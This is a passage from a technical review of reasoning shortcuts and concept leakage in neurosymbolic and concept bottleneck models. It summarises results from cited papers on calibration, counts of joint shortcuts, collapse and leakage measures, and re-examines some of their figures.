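Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, argued that independence does no harm. In their task, digit images represent a red and a green light, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and the label indicates whether the lights obey the rule that at most one is on. Two separate networks, one for each light, learned to recognise all four states. A single network with one output per state did worse, favouring the same permitted state whichever permitted state it was shown. They attribute earlier evidence against independence to training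 without examples that break the rule.

Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the traffic-light task has no shortcuts for independent models. Only the state with both lights on breaks the rule, so a model can learn what a lit light looks like from that state's label, and then what an unlit one looks like from the other labels. The two results are compatible because independence forces unjustified certainty when the labels don't determine the concepts, but is harmless when they do.

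Dropping independence doesn't by itself produce doubt either. Suppose a network has one output for each combination, and let *S* be the total probability of the combinations that have the correct label. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the score *z_m* of one of these combinations is

$$\frac{\partial \log S}{\partial z_m} = p_m\,\frac{1-S}{S}.$$

A combination with a probability of 0.3 therefore gains 1.5 times as much as one with 0.2, and the gap between them widens. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires cite a theorem by Zombori and colleagues that establishes this winner-take-all effect for a network with a single linear layer, and they reproduced it experimentally in a deeper network. The effect may also have contributed to the collapses in the 2023 experiments.

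To counter the effect, van Krieken and colleagues changed the training target to equal probabilities for all combinations that give the correct label. They compared independent models with joint ones, which have one output per combination, and with autoregressive ones, which predict the second bit given the first. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. All figures are percentages.

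| Model and target | Traffic lights: concept accuracy | Traffic lights: calibration error | XOR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary | 99.87 | 0.22 | 54.96 |
| Joint, ordinary | 69.32 | 29.74 | 45.03 |
| Joint, equal | 75.73 | 0.77 | 6.62 |
| Autoregressive, ordinary | 99.91 | 0.09 | 54.97 |
| Autoregressive, equal | 88.83 | 14.98 | 10.24 |

All five predicted more than 99 per cent of labels correctly on both tasks. The paper concludes that a well-designed autoregressive model can solve the first task and express uncertainty on the second, but its best results on the two tasks come from different targets. The equal target trains the model to be uncertain even where the data could determine the concepts, which probably explains its lower concept accuracy on the traffic lights.

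### Ensembles and diffusion models

BEARS, a method from 2024, keeps independent extractors but trains an ensemble of them, with a penalty that encourages their concepts to differ. If one member has learned the correct bits in XOR and another the flipped ones, averaging them gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. This average is not an independent model, even though each member is. It still predicts the correct label because every member does.

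In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Song and Hoehndorf (2026) ran an adapted version of BEARS on four tasks, with one extractor and with three. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Calibration error, one extractor | Calibration error, three | Concept F1, one extractor | Concept F1, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes, six concepts | 0.326 | 0.184 | 0.330 | 0.291 |
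| Digit addition | 0.170 | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.240 |
| MNIST-Half | 0.233 | 0.118 | 0.271 | 0.296 |
| Three-bit logic rule | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.728 | 0.521 |

Calibration improved on three of the four tasks, while concept F1 changed little or fell. This is roughly what the design should achieve, since an ensemble can show that the concepts are ambiguous but not which ones are right. A user would at least know which concepts to distrust or label.

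Diffusion-based extractors replace the independent model. They start with all concepts masked and reveal them in steps, with each step taking into account the concepts already revealed. In the XOR example, such a model could reveal the first bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then always make the second bit the opposite, so it would never produce (0, 0) or (1, 1). Van Krieken and colleagues, who also developed this approach, report significant improvements over independent models on the rsbench tasks.

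### Remedies from 2026

Song and Hoehndorf's own remedy adds expert knowledge as a soft preference. A rule such as "red and green lights are never on together" multiplies the weight of any combination that violates it by a factor below 1, instead of excluding it. A mistaken rule then distorts how the model weights combinations, but it can't make the true concepts impossible, as a mistaken strict rule could.

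On the driving task with six concepts, this raised concept F1 to 0.362, compared with 0.330 for the best alternative and 0.456 for a model trained on concept labels. Label accuracy was between 0.765 and 0.770 for every method, so it did not reflect these differences. On digit addition, concept F1 rose to 0.498, while no other label-only method exceeded 0.267. Most of that gain came from a preference about the order of the two digits, which the researchers had built into the data and which can't be inferred from the sum. Without this preference, concept F1 was 0.260.

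Song and Hoehndorf also report nearly correct concepts in nine of ten addition runs, but those concepts come from a decoder that combines the network's output with the rules and the predicted sum, not from the network alone. The earlier test of DeepProbLog by Bortolotti and colleagues showed that a shared extractor avoids the problem more simply.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode the rules as a matrix, so that each violated rule directly corrects the network outputs that caused the violation. They tested this on MNIST-Half, then added more sums to the training data. The table compares the method's digit accuracy, in per cent, with that of NeurASP, an older method that uses a logic solver.

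| Training sums | Matrix method | NeurASP | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41.1 | 41.1 | 0.2 | 19.1 |
| Also 0 + 2 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 19.1 |
| Also 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 0.2 | 19.1 |
| Also 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 0.2 | 19.1 |
| All three additions | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 19.1 |

A model that reads 0 and 1 correctly and 2, 3 and 4 wrongly, as both shortcuts in this task do, would score 41.1. Any solution that fits the original sums reads 0 and 1 correctly, so it scores at least 41 per cent. The last two methods score too low to have learned a shortcut, although Takemura and Inoue say that these methods struggle to escape shortcuts. A model that called every image a 0 would score 19.1. The two methods seem to have failed to fit the labels at all, perhaps because training lasted only five epochs.

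Adding 0 + 2 is enough to remove every shortcut for a shared extractor, because it fixes how 2 is read, and the sums 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 then fix 3 and 4. Yet the matrix method reached only 68.3 per cent, and came close to 100 only after two more sums, redundant in theory, were added. When no shortcuts remain, the correct concepts are the only perfect solution, but a training run may still not find them. The comparison is also weakened by the paper's worked example, in which only a 2 followed by a 3 satisfies the rule for a sum of 5, so the rule gives the model more information than the sum does.

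In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues list finding effective remedies that don't require much labelling as an open problem. Some newer methods use a few labels, such as *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), which uses one labelled example per concept.

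## Concept bottleneck models that also learn the rules

So far, the rules in the inference layer have been fixed. A concept bottleneck model usually learns its rules from the same labels that train its extractor, so a mistake in the concepts and a mistake in the rules can cancel out. Learning the rules also widens the range of acceptable solutions. For example, an extractor that flips only the first bit gets every label wrong if the rule is fixed as XOR. But if the model can learn the rule "the label is 1 when the bits are equal", it gets every label right with the same extractor, and we can still recover both true bits from the learned ones.

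### Intended semantics

Bortolotti and colleagues define the intended semantics with two equations. A model with *k* concepts meets the definition if there is a reordering π of the concepts, and an invertible function ψ₁, …, ψ_*k* for each one, such that

$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P_\pi\, g), \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P_\pi^{-1}\,\psi^{-1}(c)\big).$$

Here *P*_π reorders the concepts, ψ relabels the values of each concept separately, and β undoes both changes before applying the true rule β\*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives β(α(*g*)) = β\*(*g*) for every combination *g*. A model with the intended semantics therefore also predicts the right label for combinations that never occurred in training.

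For example, one of their trained models learned digit addition from sums alone, without being given the rule or the digits. Its table gives a sum of 8 for the learned values 0 and 0, and a sum of 7 for 0 and 1. The learned value 0 must therefore stand for the digit 4, and the learned value 1 for the digit 3. The other entries show that the values 2 to 9 stand for 6, 2, 9, 1, 5, 0, 7 and 8. Replacing the learned values with these digits gives the ordinary addition table.

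A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that reaches the maximum likelihood without having the intended semantics. It can have wrong concepts, a wrong rule, or both. For two-bit XOR, suppose the first learned bit equals the first true bit, and the second is 1 when the true bits differ. The learned rule can then output the second learned bit. All four combinations of bits stay distinct and every label is correct, but the second learned bit depends on both true bits, so renaming individual concepts cannot fix it.

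### Counting pairs of concepts and rules

To count joint shortcuts, we go through all pairs of a deterministic map α and a deterministic rule β, keep the pairs that fit the labels, and subtract those that have the intended semantics:

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{\beta \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the support}\Big\} - C.$$

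Here ℬ is the set of rules that the inference layer can learn, and *C* is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. If the extractor is unrestricted, *C* is the number of ways to relabel each concept's values, multiplied by the number of ways to reorder concepts that have equally many values. For example, an object's material and size can be swapped if each has two values, but its colour and shape can't be if there are eight colours and three shapes.

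For two-bit XOR there are 256 maps α and 16 rules β, since a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of four learned combinations. Suppose a rule assigns 1 to *n* of them. The two true combinations with label 1 can each map to any of these *n*, and the two with label 0 can each map to any of the other 4 − *n*, so the rule gives the correct labels with *n*²(4 − *n*)² maps.

| Learned rule | Number of rules | Maps that fit each rule | Fitting pairs | Pairs with the intended semantics |
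|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR or its opposite | 2 | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| Copy one bit, or its opposite | 4 | 16 | 64 | 0 |
| Single out one combination, as AND and OR do | 8 | 9 | 72 | 0 |
| Always 0 or always 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | | 168 | 8 |

Eight pairs have the intended semantics because the two bits can be in either order and each can be flipped or not (2 × 2 × 2). The other 160 pairs are joint shortcuts, compared with 15 shortcuts when the rule is fixed.

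Some of the 168 pairs differ only in entries of the rule that the model never uses. For example, if α sends 00 and 11 to 00, and 01 and 10 to 01, the model never outputs 10 or 11, so the rule can assign any label to those two. If we treat such pairs as the same, 84 remain, of which 76 are joint shortcuts.

Learning the rules also weakens remedies that work well when the rules are fixed, such as reconstruction. With a fixed XOR rule, adding reconstruction leaves four optima, all of which are renamings of the true concepts. With a learned rule, all 24 one-to-one maps of the four concept combinations remain optimal, each with its own matching rule, and 16 of them are joint shortcuts.

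Extra tasks have the same limit. Bortolotti and colleagues show that even if their labels reveal the whole combination, extra tasks can force α to be one-to-one but no more. The model can learn a new rule for every new task, so it can undo any one-to-one scrambling of the combinations. The joint count is therefore never zero when there are two or more concepts, no concept labels and no restriction on either part of the model.

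The number of reasoning shortcuts can be zero if the architecture is restricted. In digit addition with a shared extractor, pairs of identical digits have ten different sums, from 0 to 18, so the extractor must give each digit its own value. This leaves 10! = 3,628,800 combinations of extractor and inference layer that fit the data, all with the intended semantics. The theorem that a zero count also rules out uncertain extractors then applies if the inference layer satisfies extremality.

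### Named and anonymous concepts

A model can combine the earlier extractor, which flips both bits, with the XOR rule. Whether this model is wrong depends on when its concepts are named.

Suppose an engineer wrote the rule in advance, with a symbol that means "the first bit is 1". Other programs may use that symbol without checking it. A program that adds the bits would then compute 2 for an image of 00, so the flipped extractor is a shortcut. With the same network, the flip is a harmless renaming if the outputs have no names until a user compares them with some labelled images after training. The user sees that the first output is active when the first bit is 0, names it accordingly, and can add the bits correctly.

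Bortolotti and colleagues use both standards. The flipped extractor meets their definition of intended semantics, because the definition allows each bit to be relabelled and XOR undoes the change. But one of their corollaries, for fixed rules, subtracts only one pair from the number of optima. According to the proof in the appendix, only the identity map with the true rule has the intended semantics in this case. Taken literally, the definition allows four maps with the XOR rule: the identity, swapping the two bits, flipping both, and doing both the swap and the flips. That would leave 12 shortcuts, while the corollary gives 15. The two agree only if we add the convention that a fixed rule also fixes the names of the concepts.

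Other researchers also choose the standard that suits their setting. Takemura and colleagues work with named digits and count a model that swaps 1 and 2 as wrong. When Marconato and colleagues discuss learned rules in their overview, they treat a permutation of a concept's values as equivalent to the original once someone renames the values.

Whether a task is safe can depend on this choice. For XOR with a shared extractor, the flip is the only shortcut if the concepts have fixed names. If they are anonymous, the flip has the intended semantics and the joint count is zero. The runs that learned the flip in the experiment by van Krieken and colleagues therefore count as failures only if the concepts have fixed names.

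### How much larger the joint count is

Bortolotti and colleagues also counted joint shortcuts for MNIST-SumParity, a task in which the model predicts whether the sum of two digits it sees is odd. For digits "in the range [0, 4]", they report 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 joint ones. Their appendix gives 63 and about 111,000, and states that the model processes the two digits separately.

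An exact count reproduces the appendix figures only under more specific assumptions: four digits (0 to 3), one shared extractor, and a model that is free to swap the positions of the two digits. This gives 63 shortcuts and 110,592 joint shortcuts. With five digits (0 to 4), the same method gives 359 and about 116 million, which match the next row of the table. The range in the text therefore seems to be off by one, and the figure of 64 includes the correct solution.

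The table below gives exact counts for three to five digits and Bortolotti and colleagues' estimates for eight. The last column ignores differences in parts of the rule that the model never uses.

| Digits | Shortcuts, fixed rule | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | 110,592 | 120 |
| 0 to 4 | 359 | 115,834,880 | 1,480 |
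| 0 to 7 | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁶ |

Most of the gap between the second and third columns comes from entries in the rule that the extractor never uses. With four digits, an extractor that outputs only two different values uses four of the sixteen entries, and the other twelve can be filled in 4,096 ways. If we count shortcuts that differ only in unused entries as one, learning the rule roughly doubles the number of shortcuts for four digits and multiplies it by about 16 for eight.

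Unused entries do not affect the model's ordinary predictions, but they can still matter. A person who reads the learned rule as an explanation sees all its entries, including the unused ones. If an intervention sets a concept to a value that the extractor never outputs, the prediction depends on an entry that no training example has constrained.

### What trained models learn

Bortolotti and colleagues trained six kinds of model, five of which learn their inference layers. None received concept labels in the main comparison, and each model applied the same network to every digit or object separately.

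Only DeepProbLog was given the true rule. The concept bottleneck model had a weight for each pair of learned digits. Deep Symbolic Learning uses fuzzy logic and learns its rule as a truth table. The researchers also built a probabilistic version of it. A fifth model combined one learned rule with an ensemble of extractors, as in BEARS. The last was a self-explaining neural network, whose rule can change from one input to the next. The theory does not cover this model, and the researchers included it to test whether their conclusions extend further.

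Before scoring the anonymous concepts, the researchers matched learned values to true ones by correlation. Concept F1 measures how well the matched concepts agree with the true ones. Rule F1 measures how often the learned inference layer gives the right label when it receives the true concepts, renamed according to the same matching. Collapse is the share of possible concept values that the extractor never outputs on the test set. All scores are averages over five runs.

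Digit addition was the control, because it has no joint shortcuts for a shared extractor. Label F1 was between 0.91 and 0.98 for every model except the ensemble, which scored 0.76. On MNIST-SumParity, with all pairs of digits in training, label F1 was between 0.90 and 0.99.

| Model | Addition: concept F1 | Addition: rule F1 | Parity: concept F1 | Parity: rule F1 | Parity: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
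| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.99 | – | 0.43 | – | 0.36 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Its probabilistic version | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

The addition results broadly match the theory, but they depended on an entropy term added to the concept bottleneck model. Without it, label F1 was still 0.98, but concept F1 fell to 0.74 and rule F1 to 0.37. This drop doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the exact maximum likelihood, because the version without the term had a lower likelihood. But it does show that a label F1 of 0.98 is not enough to conclude that a model has found the right concepts, even on a task without joint shortcuts.

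On the parity task, no model reached a concept F1 of 0.5. The two truth-table models had a collapse of 0.80, which means that they used only two of the ten values, presumably one for even digits and one for odd. After matching, each value can be correct for only one of the five digits it covers. Those two digits therefore get an F1 of one third each and the other eight get zero, for an average of 0.07, which matches the reported score. The rule F1 was about 0.5 because a model that uses two values needs only 4 of the 100 entries in its table, so the other 96 are right about half the time.

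The results were similar on a version of Clevr, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. Each scene had two to four objects, each with a colour, shape, material and size. There were three classes of scene, one of which was scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. Label F1 was 0.99 for all three models tested, but concept F1 was between 0.19 and 0.25. The two models that learned their rules had a rule F1 of 0.01, measured on 100 randomly chosen combinations.

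Low concept scores are unsurprising here because the class rules use only two of the eight colours, so a model can't learn from the labels to distinguish the other six. Even when given the correct rules, DeepProbLog scored only 0.25.

On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, the concept bottleneck model had a label F1 of 0.62, a concept F1 of 0.43 and a rule F1 of 0.42. DeepProbLog reached 0.69 on labels and 0.44 on concepts. Neither model fitted the labels well enough for its solution to count as a joint shortcut in the strict sense. The truth-table models could not run on this dataset because 21 yes-or-no concepts would require tables with 2²¹, or about two million, entries.

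### Reversing the order of the digits

A wrong rule may go unnoticed until new combinations appear. To test this, Bortolotti and colleagues trained the concept bottleneck model on a version of the parity task that never shows an even digit followed by an odd one. The other three arrangements occur, so the training data includes 7 followed by 4 but not 4 followed by 7. The test set contains only the missing arrangement.

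They describe a simple joint shortcut for this task. The extractor outputs 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, and the inference layer subtracts the second output from the first. This gives the correct label for two even or two odd digits (0) and for an odd digit followed by an even one (1). An even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which is not a valid label.

The researchers also tried adding concept labels, and rule labels that train the inference layer directly on true digits and their correct parity.

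| Concept labels | Rule labels | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs | Rule F1, familiar pairs | Rule F1, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Without extra supervision, the model mislabelled almost every new pair, and its average score over the five runs was 0.01. The training labels don't determine how the rule applies to these pairs, so if the outcome were random, about half of the runs would have labelled them correctly. None did, so training favoured a particular wrong way of extending the rule.

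The second row is harder to explain. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that rule labels don't help because the parity task has shortcuts even when the rule is known. But those shortcuts would still give the right labels here. Addition doesn't depend on order, so a model that applied the true rule to the outputs of a shared, confident extractor would label 4 and 7 the same as 7 and 4. The model must have done something else, perhaps because its extractor spread probability over several digits. Rule labels train the inference layer only on definite digits, so they don't control how that layer responds when probability is spread over several.

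In the third row, the model could learn the right digits but the wrong rule. The new arrangement covers 25 of the 100 pairs of digits, and training doesn't constrain the rule on those pairs, so about 34 million rules (2²⁵) fit the training data perfectly when the digits are correct. Only one of them is the true rule. This kind of error can't occur when the rule is fixed.

Only full supervision of both parts produced good labels on the new pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from the rule F1 of 0.69 that even this model lacks the intended semantics. However, its label F1 was 0.97, so if its extractor reads the digits correctly, its rule must be right on almost all the new pairs. The rule score may be low because of the step that matches learned values to true ones. The score also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.27).

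### Simplicity bias and collapse

Bortolotti and colleagues attribute these failures largely to simplicity bias, training's tendency to find simple solutions even when more complex ones fit equally well. Their main evidence is collapse, where the model merges distinct concepts. For parity, sorting digits into two groups and learning four table entries is simpler than recognising ten digits and learning a hundred entries.

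Some collapse is expected even without a simplicity bias. DeepProbLog has the fixed parity rule, so its extractor can map each digit to any of five values that preserve the label. If it did this at random, it would use 6.7 of the ten values on average, a collapse of 0.33. The measured collapse of 0.36 is very close to this, so it is not in itself evidence of simplicity bias. However, the measure may understate how much DeepProbLog merges digits, because it counts a value as used even if only one test image receives it.

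For models that learn the rule as a table, most solutions involve merging. An extractor that uses only two values leaves 96 of the 100 table entries free, while one that uses all ten leaves none. If we picked one of the fitting pairs of extractor and table at random, counting every complete table separately, the extractor would use four values or fewer 99 per cent of the time. It would use exactly two only 8 per cent of the time, yet both truth-table models appear to have used exactly two in all five runs. The number of solutions therefore does not fully explain the preference for the simplest one.

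The other models fit this explanation less well. The self-explaining network had almost no collapse on the parity task, yet its concept F1 was only 0.49. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to its more flexible inference layer, which has less need for simple concepts. The concept bottleneck model also showed little collapse on the driving scenes, perhaps because it fit the labels poorly. Collapse is therefore common, but a model can learn wrong concepts without it.

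Tests of possible remedies support the same conclusion. The researchers added reconstruction, an entropy term and contrastive learning to the concept bottleneck model on the parity task, separately and together, and kept only the runs with the best label scores. Contrastive learning makes altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or blurring it, and trains the extractor to give copies of the same image similar concepts and different images different ones.

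None of these additions improved concept F1 or rule F1, and only contrastive learning consistently reduced collapse. With contrastive learning, the extractor must have used more values without making them correspond to the digits, because concept F1 would have risen to nearly 1 after matching if each digit had received its own value. The results were similar on Clevr, where the researchers tested only contrastive learning.

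Another approach is to restrict the rules that the model can learn. Bortolotti and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Goyal and colleagues that a variant of the concept bottleneck model can recover concepts with the intended semantics from labels if training also favours sparsity.

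## What concept labels fix, and information leakage

The usual way to prevent a model from learning the wrong concepts is to train it with concept labels, as Koh and colleagues did with x-rays and birds. These labels rule out most of the shortcuts counted so far. But they may not determine the inference layer's rule, and a concept that matches all its labels can still pass on information unrelated to its name.

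### What the labels determine

Suppose each image determines its concepts, every training image is labeled with its true concepts, and every combination of concepts occurs in the training data. An extractor that fits these labels perfectly then gives probability 1 to the true combination on almost every image, so the remapping α is the identity, regardless of the rules or the architecture. The task labels also give the correct output for every combination, so a model that fits both kinds of label perfectly has the intended semantics.

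Few datasets contain every combination of concept values. CUB, the set of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, has 112 yes-or-no attributes, so about 5 × 10³³ combinations are possible. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, trained models on 4,800 of its images.

When some combinations of concepts are missing from the training data, a learned inference layer can learn the wrong rule even if the concepts are labelled. Suppose pedestrians and red lights always appear together in the training scenes, and annotators label both. The inference layer learns to stop when both are present and to go when neither is. Four rules fit this data: stop whenever there is a red light, whenever there is a pedestrian, whenever there is either, or only when there are both. Only the third is correct. A model with fully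 labelled digits could learn the wrong parity rule in the same way. If a few scenes showed only a pedestrian and a few others only a red light, unlimited data would determine the rule, but such rare scenes hardly affect the average training loss.

Correlations in the training data can also mislead the extractor. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) describes a model trained on photographs from Switzerland that learns to associate "cow" with mountains. The model can match its training labels and still fail to recognize cows in flat country.

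The earlier counts for partial labels assume that labelling a combination means labelling every image that shows it. If an annotator labels only one image of a 7, a flexible network can fit that label and still misread every other 7.

### How an accurate concept leaks

Suppose a model grades knee arthritis as mild or severe, and half of the x-rays that show a bone spur come from severe cases. The concept "bone spur" is true for all of these x-rays, so it gives no information about their grade. But the extractor outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the concept, and this number can differ between mild and severe cases.

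| | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| True concept | yes | yes |
| Activation | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Concept as a person reads it (cut-off 0.5) | yes | yes |
| Grade from the inference layer (cut-off 0.75) | mild | severe |
| Grade after a radiologist sets the concept to 1 | severe | severe |

Concept accuracy and label accuracy are both 100 per cent, although someone who knew only that there was a spur could grade at most half of these knees correctly. The true concept carries no information about the grade, but the activation carries one bit, and this extra information is called concept leakage. The last row shows one way leakage does harm. When a radiologist confirms a spur that the model had already found, every mild grade changes to severe.

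Concept labels do discourage this. For an image with a spur, the concept loss is −ln *p* for an output of *p*, which averages 0.31 here and would be zero if every output were 1. But joint training, which fits both parts of the model at once, minimises

$$\lambda \times \text{concept loss} + \text{label loss},$$

where λ sets the weight of the concept labels. Without leakage, the label loss on these x-rays is at least ln 2, or 0.69. An inference layer with a sharp cut-off can bring it close to zero, so leaking pays whenever λ is below about 2.2. The extractor can also leak more cheaply. Outputs of 0.98 and 0.999 cost only 0.011 on average, so leaking still pays at a λ of 60.

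Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.999 may be hard for an inference layer to distinguish, but many models pass it the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of the probability. The logits are 3.9 and 6.9, which are easy to distinguish.

Researchers documented these problems soon after Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affect an output, and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021) showed that soft concepts (probabilities or logits) encode unwanted extra information that the inference layer can exploit.

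### Why the count misses leakage

The remapping α averages over images, so in the x-ray example it gives only an activation of 0.75 for a spur, which hides the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. If we round each activation first, α is the identity, which is the correct solution. If we don't, α is not deterministic and the count excludes it. In both cases, the leaking model is not counted as a shortcut.

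Counting works because a discrete concept has only a few possible values. A yes-or-no value carries at most one bit, but an activation has no such limit. We could divide the range from 0.5 to 1 into 200 intervals, one for each bird species in CUB. The inference layer could then read the species from the activation for "has wings", even though that concept would be correct for every bird. A hard concept, which the model rounds to 0 or 1 before passing it on, can carry extra information only by being wrong on some images.

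Even probabilities that accurately reflect uncertainty can leak information. In the earlier example of pedestrians hidden by parked vans, an output of 0.3 for "pedestrian" signals to the inference layer that a van is present, although no concept represents vans.

The theorem for tasks with no shortcuts doesn't rule out leakage in the x-ray example either. It requires the concepts to determine the label, and a bone spur doesn't determine the grade. It also requires extremality, which an inference layer with a sharp cut-off at 0.75 violates because it is as confident at 0.9 as at 1. A probabilistic layer satisfies extremality. It treats 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance of a spur, so it can be certain of "severe" at 0.9 only if it also predicts "severe" at 0.6.

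### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more the activation reveals about the label than the true concept does. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept *i* is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(c_i; y) - I(g_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where *I* is mutual information and *H*(*y*) is the entropy of the label. The x-ray example has a score of 1, the maximum. A second score does the same for pairs of concepts.

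They compared models with nearly identical accuracy. The last column is the label accuracy of an inference layer trained on the true concepts minus the model's label accuracy after a person corrects every concept.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Synthetic table | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
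| Simple 2D shapes | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Simple 2D shapes | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Rendered 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Rendered 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The last model makes no visible mistakes, but when its concepts are corrected, it is right only about a third of the time. The leakage scores distinguished the two models in each pair. Across eight test settings, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the shortfall after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, the oracle impurity score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

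Parisini and colleagues also varied the likely causes of leakage. Raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and it helped less with logits, as expected from the arithmetic above. Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Pairing a linear inference layer with a non-linear rule increased it in seven of nine. A linear layer can't compute the XOR of two bits, for example, so the model can fit the labels only if an activation already carries part of the answer.

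A low score does not by itself show that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task scores for four architectures, each trained once. The lowest score, 0.0017, belongs to a model that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, while the other three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The scores also depend on how researchers estimate mutual information. In synthetic experiments for *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of their own measure.

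*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test for leakage that doesn't require estimating information. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer reveal anything about the image or its class, and retrain the model. If it still predicts the class well, it must be getting information about the class from something other than the concept labels. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. The label-free concept bottleneck model, which learns its concepts from a vision-language model, leaked strongly because its inference layer takes continuous activations as input.

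### Whether to prevent it

The simplest way to prevent leakage is to train the two parts separately and pass only hard concepts from the first to the second. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in such models. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead draws on the information bottleneck, a principle for training a representation to keep only the information about its concept.

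Preventing leakage can greatly reduce task accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses only 22 of CUB's attributes. A model with almost no leakage identified 47.6 per cent of birds correctly. A hybrid model, which also had 500 unnamed activations, identified 73.3 per cent correctly, with almost equal concept accuracy.

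Hybrid models often ignore corrections, so Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss term that penalises wrong labels after every named concept has been set to its true value. With this term, the hybrid responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five activations it weighted most for each species were also in the non-leaking model's top five. The overlap was 4.5 between two runs of the non-leaking model, but only 2.0 between that model and a hybrid without the term.

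Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that this kind of leakage is benign and that a partial explanation is still useful. But the comparison covers only the largest weights, not the combined effect of the 500 unnamed activations. That effect must be large, because the hybrid is about 26 points more accurate.

Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for high-risk uses. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. The model may encode signs of spread in "tumour grade", and a doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for the wrong reason. Parisini and colleagues advise against using a concept-based model for the task if nobody can annotate the missing concepts. A hybrid model reduces this danger by keeping the extra information in separate activations,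 but the doctor still can't check that information.

They also question whether leakage must be harmless if a model responds well to corrections. Concept embedding models represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the vector that matches the truth. If training includes such corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the label into whichever vector is correct. Corrections then improve accuracy partly through leakage. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on two of five datasets, including CUB.

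### Naming variables that are already separate

A network needs far fewer concept labels if it has already separated the concepts without them. Fokkema and colleagues assume that each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one concept. The labels are then needed only to match each variable to its concept and to learn how to convert the variable's values into the concept's values.

Their method predicts each concept from all the learned variables by regression, with a penalty that favours using as few variables as possible. It then chooses the one-to-one matching with the largest total weight. For *d* concepts, the matching is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of fully labelled examples is at least

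$$n \ge \frac{64K^2\sigma^2}{E^2}\left(p + \sqrt{8p\ln\tfrac{d}{\delta}} + 8\ln\tfrac{d}{\delta}\right).$$

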